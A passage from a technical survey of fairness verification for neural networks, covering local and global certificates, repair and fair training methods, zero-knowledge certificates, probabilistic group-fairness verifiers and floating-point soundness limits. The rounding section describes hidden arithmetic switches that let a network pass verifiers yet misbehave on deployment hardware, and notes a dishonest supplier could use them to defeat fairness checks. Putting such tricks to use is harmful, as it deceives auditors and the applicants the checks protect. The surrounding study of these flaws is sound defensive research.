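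The German Credit network was reported to be robust for all input distances when its confidence is at least 75%, but this may hold only because its confidence never reaches 75%. If the result covers distances large enough to make every pair of applicants "close", a single applicant at or above the threshold would force the network to give everyone the same class. The network uses both classes, since counterexamples were found at lower thresholds, so no applicant could reach the threshold. To judge a certificate of this kind, a user needs to know what share of people do reach it.

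The boundary problem comes from allowing tolerances in the unprotected attributes. If those attributes must match exactly, a lender's network can switch from rejection to approval at some income and still be individually fair, as long as the switch happens at the same income for men and women. Fairness is then achievable without a confidence threshold, and using one only removes borderline applicants from the guarantee.

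## Certificates for single individuals, and their use in training and repair

A local fairness certificate covers one person, whereas a global fairness proof has to cover every pair of similar people the input format can describe. For an applicant x, let S(x) be the set of people similar to x, meaning everyone who matches x apart from the protected attribute and, if the definition has tolerances, small differences in other attributes. The certificate proves that the network gives everyone in S(x) the same class as x.

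This problem takes far less computation to solve. Since x is known, one run of the network gives the class that everyone else in S(x) must get, and the verifier no longer needs a second copy of the network. S(x) is also small, so most neurons are stable and even crude bounds may be enough.

Suppose an applicant to the hiring network from the first section has a score of 3 and two years of experience, and experience may differ by a year. S(x) then contains women and men with a score of 3 and one to three years of experience. Plain interval arithmetic puts h₁ between 7.2 and 10.1 and h₂ between 0 and 1.3. The output is therefore at least 0.2 × 7.2 − 1.3 = 0.14, so every applicant in S(x) passes. Over the whole domain, the same calculation gives a lower bound of −2.1, which is inconclusive. Without tolerances, running the network once for each value of the protected attribute is usually enough.

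Local certificates also avoid the problem that tolerances cause for global ones. A lender's network can use income and still be certified for most applicants, because only those close to the decision boundary will fail.

A local certificate proves nothing about people outside S(x). Certifying everyone in a dataset can still leave some people uncovered, as Khedr and Shoukry found when they compared local and global checks.

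### FairNNV

FairNNV, the fairness module of the NNV3 toolbox, issues local certificates for people in a test set. VeriVITAL's *Fairness Verification (FairNNV)*, part of the toolbox's documentation, describes the steps. FairNNV represents S(x) by a star set, which is like a zonotope except that its terms can be constrained by any list of linear inequalities. It passes this set through the network and checks that every reachable output has the class the network gave x. The analysis is exact because, if a neuron is on for part of the set and off for the rest, FairNNV splits the set in two and continues with both pieces.

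In September 2026, *NNV3* reported results for two Adult Census networks, a small one with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and a medium one with a single hidden layer of 50. When ε is zero, only the protected attribute changes. Otherwise, the unprotected attributes may also differ by up to ε.

| ε | Small: certified | Time per person | Medium: certified | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
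| 0 | 89% | 0.78 s | 87% | 0.72 s |
| 0.01 | 87% | 0.89 s | 86% | 2.64 s |
| 0.02 | 84% | 1.06 s | 84% | 5.76 s |
| 0.03 | 81% | 1.40 s | 82% | 10.10 s |
| 0.05 | 69% | 2.17 s | 71% | 21.75 s |
| 0.07 | 50% | 3.41 s | 50% | 39.73 s |
| 0.10 | 22% | 5.53 s | 27% | 98.70 s |

*NNV3* does not state how many people were in the sample, so the two-point gap between the networks in the first row may be due to chance. The paper also doesn't separate proved violations from unknown results.

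The steep decline does not measure discrimination. If the attributes are scaled from 0 to 1, as is usual, an ε of 0.1 lets age vary by about seven years in either direction, and other attributes can vary at the same time. S(x) then includes people who share x's protected attribute but differ in age, so even a network that ignored the protected attribute would fail the test for everyone near its decision boundary.

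The time per person rose sevenfold for the small network and about 137-fold for the medium one. A wider set makes more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron can double the number of pieces.

Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) used FairNNV to check networks trained by adversarial debiasing, in which a second network tries to guess the protected attribute from the first network's predictions, and training penalises the first network when the guesses are good. The improvements on ordinary fairness metrics differed from the changes in verified scores, so they recommend including verification when choosing between models.

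### Learning a representation with a certificate

Because local bounds are cheap, developers can use them during training. The method in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (2020), known as LCIFR, splits the network in two. An encoder turns a person's attributes into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a classifier makes the decision from that list. Training the encoder pulls the representations of similar people together. The certificate for a person x then combines two proofs:

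1. The encoder maps everyone in S(x) to within a distance δ of x's own representation.
2. The classifier gives the same class to every point within δ of that representation.

Together, the two proofs imply that everyone in S(x) gets the same decision. The second proof establishes ordinary local robustness, for which verifiers and training methods already exist. Whoever builds the classifier needs to know δ but not the definition of similarity, so a data owner could prepare one representation for several classifiers.

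The split loses some precision. The classifier must give the same class to every point within δ of the person's representation, including points that don't represent any similar person. A person can therefore fail the second check even though the combined network treats all similar people alike.

Defining S(x) is difficult for images, because a tolerance on each pixel can't describe the same face with a different skin tone. In *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) use a generative model, which produces images from lists of numbers, and define similar people as those whose lists differ in certain ways. They report that their method increases certified individual fairness by up to 90% without significantly reducing usefulness for the task. These certificates depend on how well the generative model captures the people who should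 count as similar.

### Repairing a trained network

Ma and colleagues published ProF, a method for repairing trained networks, in May 2026. ProF picks 100 people at random from the training data and changes the network's weights until it can prove that the network is fair within each person's similar set.

ProF first computes a box around the last hidden layer's values for each similar set. The sum of the widths of the box's sides limits how far apart the values for any two people in the set can be. ProF then shrinks the boxes by gradient descent while also training on up to 500 labelled records to preserve accuracy. If a box shrank to a point, the last layer would receive identical values for everyone in that set and give them all the same decision.

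Gradient descent doesn't guarantee that the boxes become small enough, so ProF then adjusts the last layer. For each of the 100 people, the output must be either at least zero throughout S(x) or below zero throughout S(x). A mixed-integer program finds the smallest total change to the last layer that satisfies all 100 conditions. It uses one yes-or-no variable per person to choose between the two options, so the number of these variables doesn't depend on the size of the network.

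Ma and colleagues' two-input network, used earlier to compare abstract domains, shows why precise bounds matter here. Its output is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂. Suppose x₁ is a protected attribute between 0 and 8, and x₂ may differ by 1. A person at (4, 0) gets 0.2, but a similar person at (8, 1) gets −0.6, so the decisions differ. To fix this, ProF has to move the two output weights of −0.1 closer to zero:

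| Description of the hidden values | Largest possible h₁ + h₂ | New weights | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 28 | −0.036 | 0.129 |
| Linear bounds | 19.6 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| Exact set | 16 | −0.0625 | 0.075 |

Looser bounds force larger changes, which tend to cost more accuracy. ProF therefore uses linear bounds for this step. They create a difficulty, because the program has to choose the new weights and find the worst-case hidden values at the same time, and the output multiplies the two. Ma and colleagues remove the product with linear-programming duality:

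min {cᵀp : Ap ≤ d} = max {−λᵀd : Aᵀλ = −c, λ ≥ 0}

Here p contains the inputs and hidden values, c contains the new weights, and A and d define the linear bounds. The left side multiplies the unknown weights by the unknown hidden values, while the right side has no hidden values and includes the weights only in a linear equation. Any λ that satisfies the constraints gives a sound lower bound on the output once the last layer's constant is added.

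Ma and colleagues tested ProF on nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute, using networks from the Fairify and FairQuant studies. The table gives the average share of people whose decision changes with the protected attribute. GRFT, the best competing method, retrains a network to reduce output differences between known unfair pairs.

| Where measured | Before repair | GRFT | ProF |
|---|---|---|---|
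| The 100 people used for repair | 9.22% | 2.78% | 0% |
| Full dataset | 10.56% | 3.02% | 0.43% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 1.31% | 0.33% |

Only the zero in the first row is guaranteed. When gender is the protected attribute and everything else must match, that guarantee covers 200 inputs, which anyone could check by running the network. The reductions that Ma and colleagues emphasise, 95.93% on full datasets and 93.16% on the input space, compare measured rates before and after repair. They are good evidence that the repair generalises, but they don't prove anything about people outside the 100 sets. If one input in 100,000 were still unfair, the German Credit domain of 435 trillion inputs would contain more than four billion unfair ones.

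Ma and colleagues also ran four tools that search for unfair inputs, which is a harder test than random sampling. After repair, the tools found 84% to 95% fewer violations on average, but for race in Adult Census, one tool still found 74% as many as before. On the full dataset, ProF also left more people unfairly treated by race than GRFT did (1.48% compared with 0.64%).

Measured unfairness also differs greatly between real records and random inputs. Before repair, 44.86% of the people in Compas would have received a different decision at some other age, but this was true of only 10.94% of random inputs. In German Credit, the rate of unfairness by age was lower for real records (2.90%) than for random inputs (8.77%).

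Repair took 18 seconds on average and reduced accuracy by 2.27 percentage points. The German Credit results show no unfair inputs in either sample, but both repaired networks were 69.67% accurate, about the same as a network that approves everyone. Repair may have produced networks that approve nearly everyone, which could be checked by measuring the share of applicants they approve.

ProF also works when the fairness definition allows an attribute such as working hours or loan amount to differ slightly. It again removed every violation from the 100 repaired sets, and the average unfair rate fell by about 92% on both the full datasets and the random inputs.

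### Training that starts from a fair network

Zhang and Sun aim for a stronger result, fairness over the whole domain, without verifying the trained network. They start from a network that a verifier has proved fair and design the training so that each update should keep it fair.

The initial weights are random numbers close to zero. Fairify certified six untrained networks, one for each dataset, in 2 to 38 minutes. Each had 124 hidden neurons. These proofs are easy, probably because an untrained network of this kind gives nearly everyone the same class. The initial Adult Census network was 75.4% accurate, about the same as predicting a low income for everyone.

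During training, Zhang and Sun use randomised response, a survey technique from 1965 that protects people's answers to sensitive questions by adding random errors. If the protected attribute has k possible values, the algorithm keeps a person's true value with probability

p = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1)

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other values at random. With two values and γ = 0, p is one half and the attribute becomes pure noise.

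The proof considers the difference f(x, s₁) − f(x, s₂), where f is now the network's numerical output. The difference starts at zero if the protected attribute has no effect. Zhang and Sun argue that an update keeps it at zero if, for each weight, the gradients of the output for the different protected values are either all equal or add up to zero. They propose choosing γ so that the relevant gradients average to zero under the random replacement, and conclude that training is guaranteed to preserve fairness.

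This conclusion does not follow from the proof. The argument requires equal outputs, but Fairify checks only for equal classes. If a woman's output is 0.0010 and a matching man's is 0.0011, they get the same class, but their outputs already differ and training could increase the difference. Setting every weight leading from the protected attribute to zero would give a valid starting point.

The proof also treats the network as linear in its weights near their current values. This is accurate for very small updates, but the errors can accumulate over thousands of steps. A single number γ also has to satisfy a separate equation for each relevant weight and each x. Zhang and Sun solve these equations before training, although the gradients change with every update. They don't report the value of γ they used.

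The most serious problem is that the theorem concerns the average update rather than the one the algorithm makes. For example, a single neuron might have output ux + ws, where s is −1 for women and 1 for men, and both weights start at zero. The gradient for w is s, so its two values add up to zero as required. With γ = 0, the average update to w is also zero. But Zhang and Sun train on batches of 64 people, and in the first batch the 64 random signs cancel exactly only about one time in ten. Otherwise w moves away from zero, and a woman and a man with the same value of ux get different decisions if that value is close enough to zero.

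Zhang and Sun do address random variation. If an update has variance σ² and the algorithm averages over n samples, the probability of a change larger than τ is at most σ²/(nτ²). More samples make a large change less likely but do not rule it out.

Zhang and Sun verified only the initial networks. They consider it unnecessary to run a verifier on the trained ones, though doing so would have tested the claim directly. For the trained networks, they changed the protected attribute of each person in a test set and checked whether the decision changed. The table compares ordinary training, LCIFR and their method. "Fair" is the percentage of people whose decision stayed the same. Health is a set of medical claims records used to predict mortality, and Law is used to predict whether students pass the bar exam.

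| Dataset and attribute | Fair: ordinary | Fair: LCIFR | Fair: Zhang and Sun | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: LCIFR | Accuracy: Zhang and Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census, gender | 96.36 | 100 | 100 | 83.30 | 83.10 | 83.23 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 84.19 | 99.94 | 100 | 89.00 | 88.50 | 88.51 |
| German Credit, age | 88.50 | 100 | 100 | 75.50 | 74.50 | 75.50 |
| Compas, race | 90.11 | 100 | 100 | 72.53 | 66.37 | 67.75 |
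| Health, gender | 64.10 | 99.10 | 100 | 80.70 | 80.90 | 80.70 |
| Law, gender | 25.60 | 51.10 | 100 | 84.41 | 84.40 | 84.40 |

Zhang and Sun's method scored 100% in all nine combinations they tested. Its accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of ordinary training except on Compas, where it fell by almost five points. A 2023 method by Wicker and colleagues, which gives guarantees for populations close to the training data, also reached 100% in seven of the nine, but its accuracy on Compas was only 55.37%. Training on Adult Census took 122 seconds with Zhang and Sun's method, about 2% longer than ordinary training, and 497 seconds with LCIFR.

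These results are strong for a training method, but they were measured on samples. The German Credit test set has 200 people, so the true rate of unfair decisions could be as high as about 1.5% even if none are found in the test set.

The operator can get the guarantee that Zhang and Sun seek much more simply, by replacing everyone's protected attribute with the same fixed value before running the network. Two people who differ only in that attribute then become identical inputs and get the same decision. Neither Zhang and Sun nor Ma and colleagues compare their methods with this one, so it is unclear how much more accuracy their more elaborate methods preserve. When the definition has tolerances, fixing the attribute is not enough because similar people can still differ in other ways, so local bounds are more useful.

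### Certificates that keep the weights secret

A lender may be unwilling to show its network's weights to applicants or auditors. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) certifies the fairness of neural networks using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The owner first publishes a commitment, a piece of data that hides the weights but prevents the owner from substituting different ones later. For a particular applicant, the owner then computes a local certificate and proves that the committed weights satisfy it. Anyone can check this proof.

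Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified but Private* that FairProof goes through the possible patterns of active neurons, so its running time can grow exponentially, and that it supports networks with only about 100 parameters. Their system, PANDA, published in August 2026, uses CROWN's linear bounds instead.

Computation inside a zero-knowledge proof is slow, so PANDA first runs CROWN outside the proof and then proves only that the resulting bounds are valid. For a ReLU, it proves that the upper line meets the function at both ends of the range and that the lower line passes through zero with a slope of 0 or 1. For S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, an upper line is valid over the whole range if it is not below the curve at four points (the two ends of the range and the two places where the curve has the same slope as the line). The gap between line and curve can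 only be smallest at one of these points. Either of the equal-slope points may lie outside the range, and revealing whether it does would leak information about the weights, so PANDA uses a version of the test that does not distinguish these cases.

For image classifiers with 2.9 million parameters, PANDA took about four to six minutes to produce a proof and 10 to 14 seconds to check it. CROWN alone took about half a second. Almost all the tests concerned robustness, but an owner could build a fairness certificate from such proofs by issuing one proof for each value of the protected attribute, all with the same class.

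The only test on a fairness benchmark used a single input to FairProof's Adult Census network, which has layers of 8 and 2 neurons:

| System | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | 66 s | 0.02 s | 19 KB |
| PANDA | 35 s | 1.21 s | 4 MB |

Here PANDA is faster than FairProof for the lender but slower for the applicant. Even with PANDA, a lender would need about half a minute of processor time per applicant on this tiny network.

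Zhong and colleagues acknowledge two gaps between PANDA's design and what it currently guarantees. Zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, so PANDA rounds the weights and bounds, and nobody has proved that passing the rounded checks implies robustness, even for the rounded network. In the Adult Census test, rounding changed the bounds by 12.6%. Azkaban, a competing system from 2026, accounts for rounding soundly, but its proofs take longer to produce and are much larger. The other gap is that PANDA's released code uses simplified cryptographic components that do not provide zero knowledge, so it is unsuitable for protecting confidential weights.

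Zhong and colleagues also warn that owners could present certificates selectively. A lender could publish thousands of valid certificates for applicants its network treats fairly and none for the others. Because the weights are secret, outsiders couldn't run the network to find the missing cases.

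## Group fairness: adding up the probability of input regions

Group fairness compares how often a network accepts people from different groups. In its most common form, demographic parity, the acceptance rates must be close. Write r_A for the rate of a disadvantaged group and r_B for the rate of an advantaged one. Demographic parity then requires either

r_A / r_B ≥ γ or |r_A − r_B| ≤ τ,

and a common choice for γ is 0.8. These rates depend on who applies, so a verifier needs a population model as well as the network. A population model is a probability distribution over the inputs.

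### From boxes to acceptance rates

Suppose a verifier has divided the inputs into boxes and bounded the network's output on each. The network certainly accepts everyone in some boxes and certainly rejects everyone in others, and the remaining boxes are undecided. For a group g, let S_g be the share of the group in accepted boxes and V_g the share in rejected boxes. Then

S_g ≤ r_g ≤ 1 − V_g

S_A / (1 − V_B) ≤ r_A / r_B ≤ (1 − V_A) / S_B.

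The verifier certifies the network once the lower bound on the ratio reaches γ, and proves a violation once the upper bound falls below γ. It can divide each group's inputs differently because it doesn't need to compare matching people across groups.

The hiring network from the first section treats men worse than matching women in six of 30 pairs. To check its demographic parity, take a population with these invented shares:

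| Applicants | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Score 3 to 5 | 70% | 75% |
| Score 2, up to three years of experience | 16% | 12% |
| Score 2, four or five years | 4% | 3% |
| Score 1 | 10% | 10% |

The next table shows the limits after each cut, using triangle bounds and γ = 0.8.

| Cuts so far | Women's pass rate | Men's pass rate | Men's rate divided by women's | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1–2 from 3–5 | 70% to 100% | 75% to 100% | 0.75 to 1.43 | undecided |
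| Score 1 from 2 | 90% to 100% | 75% to 90% | 0.75 to 1.00 | undecided |
| Men with score 2, by experience | 90% to 100% | 87% | 0.87 to 0.97 | certified |

The verifier reaches a verdict without determining the network's decisions for women with a score of 1. If the requirement were a difference of at most ten percentage points, the verifier would have to continue, because the difference could still be anything from 3 to 13 points.

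The network therefore satisfies demographic parity for this population but violates individual fairness.

### FairSquare

A program can also be individually fair but violate group fairness. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) describes a hiring program that is individually fair because it never reads an applicant's ethnicity. It hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone whose years of experience minus their college's rank exceeds −5. In the population model, belonging to a minority lowers an applicant's college by five places in the ranking. The verifier FairSquare proved that the ratio of hiring rates is below the required 0.9. When Albarghouthi and colleagues changed the rule to multiply years of experience by five, FairSquare proved that the ratio is above 0.9.

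FairSquare first rewrites the ratio without conditional probabilities:

(Pr[hired and minority] × Pr[not minority]) / (Pr[hired and not minority] × Pr[minority]).

Each term is the volume of a region of the input space, weighted by the population model. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016), which describes a forerunner of FairSquare, notes that computing such a volume exactly is #P-hard even for one convex polytope, which makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. A box is much easier if the attributes are independent, because its probability is then the product of one probability per attribute.

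FairSquare translates the program and the population model into a logical formula and uses an SMT solver to find a box that lies entirely inside the region. It adds the box's probability to a lower bound, then searches for another box that doesn't overlap the first. It lowers the upper bound in the same way, using boxes outside the region. The bounds converge to the exact probability, but the solver calls are slow. The neural networks in FairSquare's benchmark have only two or three inputs and one or two hidden neurons.

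### Branch and bound with probabilities

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, replace the solver with bounds on the network. For each probability in the ratio, their tool, PV, repeats these steps:

1. Take the undecided boxes with the highest probability.
2. Bound the network's output on each of them with CROWN.
3. Add the probability of accepted boxes to the lower bound, and subtract that of rejected boxes from the upper bound.
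4. Split each remaining box along one attribute.

PV combines the latest bounds into limits on the ratio and stops when those limits are enough to decide whether the network is fair. It starts with the most probable boxes, so it spends little time on combinations of attributes that hardly anyone has. It can also handle attributes with no upper limit, because the probability of the unbounded part shrinks as PV makes cuts at higher values.

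PV is sound if the network bounds are, although Boetius and colleagues do not account for floating-point rounding. They also prove it complete, provided that the ratio does not equal γ exactly and the network is not exactly tied between its two classes for a positive share of the population. The proof requires a splitting rule that eventually cuts every attribute. The rule in their experiments, which picks the most helpful cut as estimated by interval arithmetic, does not guarantee this, but a variant that regularly cuts the widest attribute does and performed about as well.

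On FairSquare's benchmark, Boetius and colleagues combined three networks with three population models and two fairness definitions, demographic parity and a version restricted to people aged 18 or over. PV solved all 18 problems, the slowest in 56 seconds. FairSquare solved 14 within the 15-minute limit. On those 14, PV took a median of 4 seconds and FairSquare took 44.

MiniACSIncome is a harder test built from US census records. Its networks use one to eight attributes, always including sex, the protected attribute, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The table gives results for networks with ten hidden neurons on a ten-year-old desktop computer without a graphics card.

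| Attributes | Combinations of values | PV's time | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 s | violated |
| 2 | 16 | 41 s | violated |
| 3 | 382 | 2 min | violated |
| 4 | 38,000 | 4 min | violated |
| 5 | 190,000 | 6 min | violated |
| 6 | 1.7 million | 11 min | violated |
| 7 | 31 million | 22 min | violated |
| 8 | 2.4 billion | over 1 hour | undecided |

The network with one attribute predicts a high income for every man and for no woman, so the ratio is zero. Running the network twice would show this.

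Boetius and colleagues report that running the network on every combination of attribute values was faster than PV for up to three attributes and slower for more. But their enumeration may have been inefficient. At a million runs per second, 31 million combinations would take about half a minute and 2.4 billion would take 40 minutes, not counting the time to compute each combination's probability. PV's advantage is clearer when attributes are continuous, as in FairSquare's benchmark, because enumeration is impossible.

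With four attributes, PV took about the same time for networks of up to 10,000 hidden neurons. Boetius and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the larger networks were no more accurate and may have had equally simple decision boundaries. Fairness varied more than accuracy. A network with 2,000 hidden neurons satisfied demographic parity and one with 4,000 did not, although both were 75% accurate.

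### The population model

A different population model can change the verdict on the same network. In the hiring example, suppose 30% of men had a score of 1 and only 55% had a score of 3 or more, with the other shares unchanged. The men's pass rate would fall to 67%, the ratio would be at most 0.74, and the same boxes would prove a violation.

The simplest population models treat all attributes as independent, which ignores, for example, that older people have had more time to gain qualifications. A Bayesian network represents such links by making the distribution of some attributes depend on the values of others. A developer can also fit a model to data, for instance by describing ages as a mixture of several bell curves. PV accepts any model that has a formula for the probability of a box. There is no such formula for correlated normal variables, so PV generates them from independent ones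 by adding a linear layer in front of the network.

FairSquare's benchmark uses one model with independent attributes and two Bayesian networks, the second of which prevents anyone from having more years of education than years of age. All three give some probability to impossible values such as negative ages. Boetius and colleagues repeated the tests after restricting each attribute to a realistic range. Seven of the nine combinations of network and population model kept their verdict on demographic parity. The two that changed both involve the network with three inputs:

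| Population model | Original ranges | Realistic ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attributes | fair | fair |
| First Bayesian network | fair | unfair |
| Second Bayesian network | fair | unfair |

When the test covered only people aged 18 or over, the three-input network also became unfair with the first Bayesian network, and PV ran out of time with the second.

Boetius and colleagues advise against fitting the population model to the network's training data. They recommend that domain experts build it, and suggest that an auditor could choose a population likely to expose unfairness. FairQuant instead gives every combination of attributes equal weight when computing its rates.

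### Regions that are not boxes

Boxes fit a slanted decision boundary poorly, so some methods use polytopes, which can have slanted sides. Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*, compute each group's acceptance region exactly, as a union of polytopes. They propose three measures:

- The weighted symmetric difference adds the share of each group that the network accepts but would reject as members of the other group. It is a measure of individual unfairness weighted by population.
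- The volumetric symmetric difference uses plain volume instead, so it needs no population model.
- Net preference applies one group's acceptance rule to both groups and compares the resulting rates. This isolates the effect of attributes that correlate with group membership. (The printed formula uses each group's own rule, which contradicts this description.)

Randomly shuffling race in the training data often did well on the first measure. Unlike shuffling, adding training examples chosen to reduce the effect of race also greatly reduced net preference.

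Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues compute the regions exactly but approximate their probabilities. They divide the input space into a grid and use a single density value for each cell, so the results are estimates rather than proved bounds. With 11 continuous attributes and ten intervals for each, the grid has 100 billion cells. They also say the method needs only black-box access to the network, but computing the polytopes requires its weights.

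Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, approximate these regions instead. The preimage of a decision is the set of inputs that lead to it. Their tool, PREMAP2, gets polytopes from the linear bounds that other verifiers reduce to a single number. For women in the hiring network, the triangle relaxation gives

output ≥ 0.529x₁ − 0.017x₃ − 0.643,

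where x₁ is the score and x₃ is experience. The lowest value over the whole domain is −0.2, which settles nothing. But every woman for whom the right-hand side is positive must pass, and that includes all women with a score of 2 or more. One polytope therefore covers 90% of the women in the invented population without any cuts.

PREMAP2 improves the approximation by splitting on whether neurons are on or off, which produces a union of polytopes. It can find polytopes that lie inside the preimage or polytopes that together contain it. It estimates their volumes by random sampling, gives confidence intervals, and supports non-uniform populations. One of its case studies compares outcomes for different groups.

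*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) also splits on neurons and bounds the probability of each case. Wang and Tsiotras tested it on robustness to random noise rather than fairness, allowing two minutes per problem. The table compares PV with the better of *BaB-prob*'s two versions on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Solved by PV | Solved by BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 100% | 95% |
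| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| safenlp | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

Input splitting did better on problems with few inputs, and neuron splitting did better on those with many. Fairness datasets with 13 to 20 attributes fall in between, so these results don't show which method would work better on them. BaB-prob is sound and complete if it computes the probabilities exactly, but in these tests it estimated them by sampling, with more than 99.99% confidence on nearly all problems.

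### Sampling the population

A simpler method is to draw random people from the population model, run the network on them and count acceptances. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) introduced VeriFair, which keeps sampling until it can give a verdict with a chosen chance of error. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 119,000 random people are enough to estimate one acceptance rate to within a percentage point, with a one-in-ten-billion chance of a larger error. VeriFair needs a stricter inequality because it repeatedly checks whether it can stop.

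The number of samples does not depend on the size of the network, so VeriFair could handle a network more than 100,000 times larger than those in earlier fairness proofs. The paper acknowledges that FairSquare's guarantee is stronger in theory, because FairSquare never gives a wrong verdict, but argues that VeriFair's error settings are too small to matter in practice.

Boetius and colleagues prefer bounds that are certain to hold for high-risk uses, and show that these can also be quick to compute. For one ACAS Xu network, exactly 1.43% of inputs violate a safety property. PV proved in ten seconds that the share is at most 2.92%, while ε-ProVe, which uses sampling, took 65 seconds to give an upper bound of 3.61% with 99.9% confidence. Plain sampling would give a better estimate, to within 0.1 percentage points at the same confidence, with about 150,000 runs of the network.

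The case for proof is weaker for group fairness than for individual fairness. A single violation makes a network individually unfair, and a sample can easily miss a rare one, but a rare violation barely changes a group's acceptance rate. A one-in-ten-billion chance of error is also negligible compared with the uncertainty in the population model. Boxes still have a practical advantage when that model is in doubt, because the decisions proved for them hold for any population. An auditor can therefore recompute the limits for a new population without running the network again.

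## What a fairness certificate establishes

A fairness certificate is a theorem about a mathematical function. A lender makes decisions with a program that only approximates this function, using inputs that describe applicants incompletely. A correct theorem can therefore fail to protect an applicant, either because the program behaves differently from the function or because the definition of fairness does not cover what the network does to that person.

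### Rounding in the deployed network

Most verifiers model networks in exact real arithmetic, but computers keep a fixed number of digits and round after every operation. Rounding can change a verdict in the hiring network from the first section. In exact arithmetic, both terms of the output equal 0.5 for a man with a score of 1 and no experience, so the output is zero and he fails, although the matching woman passes. In double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits, 0.7 − 0.2 comes out as 0.49999999999999994, so his output is slightly above zero and he passes. In single precision, which keeps about seven, the same subtraction gives exactly 0.5 and he fails again. The same weights therefore produce six violations in single precision and five in double precision.

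In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating-point rounding errors to attack MIPVerify, a complete verifier for image classifiers. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust around it, then used the verifier to find a permitted variation very close to the decision boundary. They randomly changed small patches of that variation, by at most 0.0000002 per pixel, until the real network misclassified it. They repeated this for several implementations of the same network, each of which needs its own misclassified image because it rounds differently. A fairness verifier that covers a whole domain has the same problem wherever someone's output is close enough to the threshold.

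*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact function, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed network. A verifier that calculates with perfect precision achieves only theoretical soundness. The deployed network's output also depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers. For example, in double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order varies with the hardware, the software and the batch size, and sometimes between runs.

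Szász and colleagues used sums like these as hidden switches in a network that classifies handwritten digits. On one GPU setup, a network with such a switch classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11% one at a time. They tested eight verifiers, including DeepPoly, DeepZ and β-CROWN, on four kinds of hidden switch. Every verifier missed at least two, although one of these two never activated on any system the researchers tried.

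A dishonest supplier could use the same trick to build a network that passes a fairness check but discriminates on the lender's hardware. For networks built honestly, the risk is much smaller and limited to applicants very close to the threshold, where two identical applicants could get different decisions because the computer processed them in different batches.

According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation becomes practically sound if the deployed system always adds in the same order and the verifier copies that order, along with the system's precision and rounding. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors are easier to bound. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for robustness.

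A safety margin may be enough to account for rounding error in small tabular networks. The rounding error of a sum has a known upper limit for any order of addition, so a verifier could issue a certificate only when its bounds clear the threshold by more than that limit. In the hiring network, every output except the zero is at least 0.04 from the threshold, and the double-precision errors are far smaller than a billionth. The limit grows with the size of the weights, so the verifier would not certify a network containing a hidden switch with enormous weights.

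The fairness tools do little about differences between the network they verify and the deployed program. The proofs for Libra (Urban et al.) and PV (Boetius et al.) leave out rounding. Fairify extracts the weights and rebuilds the network as Python functions, so it verifies a translation of the deployed program. Running the deployed code on a reported pair of inputs, or on every input in a small domain, avoids the problem.

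A certificate also applies only to the version of the network that was verified. Fairify's certificates for heuristically pruned networks hold only if the lender deploys the pruned copies, and a lender that retrains its network needs a new certificate.

### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers themselves contain mistakes. Jia and Rinard report that other researchers found both MIPVerify and Reluplex giving wrong results on large benchmarks. Szász and colleagues describe a 2021 attack by Zombori and others that exploits numerical errors in the optimisation solvers many complete verifiers use. In their tests, the attack made MIPVerify give wrong results but did not affect DeepPoly or DeepZ, which use no such solver. Benussi and colleagues' fairness method relies on a solver of this type.

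A verifier's rules for passing bounds through a layer may also be wrong. Designers usually prove these rules sound by hand, which takes considerable expertise. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a tool that automates the proof. The designer writes the rules in a small language, in which DeepPoly takes about 20 lines. ProveSound then builds a fragment of a network with variables in place of the weights and values, so that the fragment represents every place in any network where the rule could apply. An SMT solver looks for values that satisfy the bounds before the rule is applied but violate the bounds it produces. If there are none, the rule is sound for networks of any size.

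Suppose a designer miscopies the upper edge of the triangle relaxation, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), as h ≤ uz/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 1, the faulty rule limits h to at most 0.5 when z = 1, but the neuron outputs 1. The solver would find values like these and expose the mistake.

Singh and colleagues check a verifier's mathematics but not its code, because the main libraries are large and hard to analyse. Programming errors can therefore go undetected. This kind of check is relevant to Libra, which can use DeepPoly as a domain in its forward pass. However, it doesn't cover the steps that fairness tools add, such as dividing the population, comparing groups and adding up shares. The flaw in Fairify's printed algorithm, which can divide people by a protected attribute, is in one of those steps.

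### Proxies for the protected attribute

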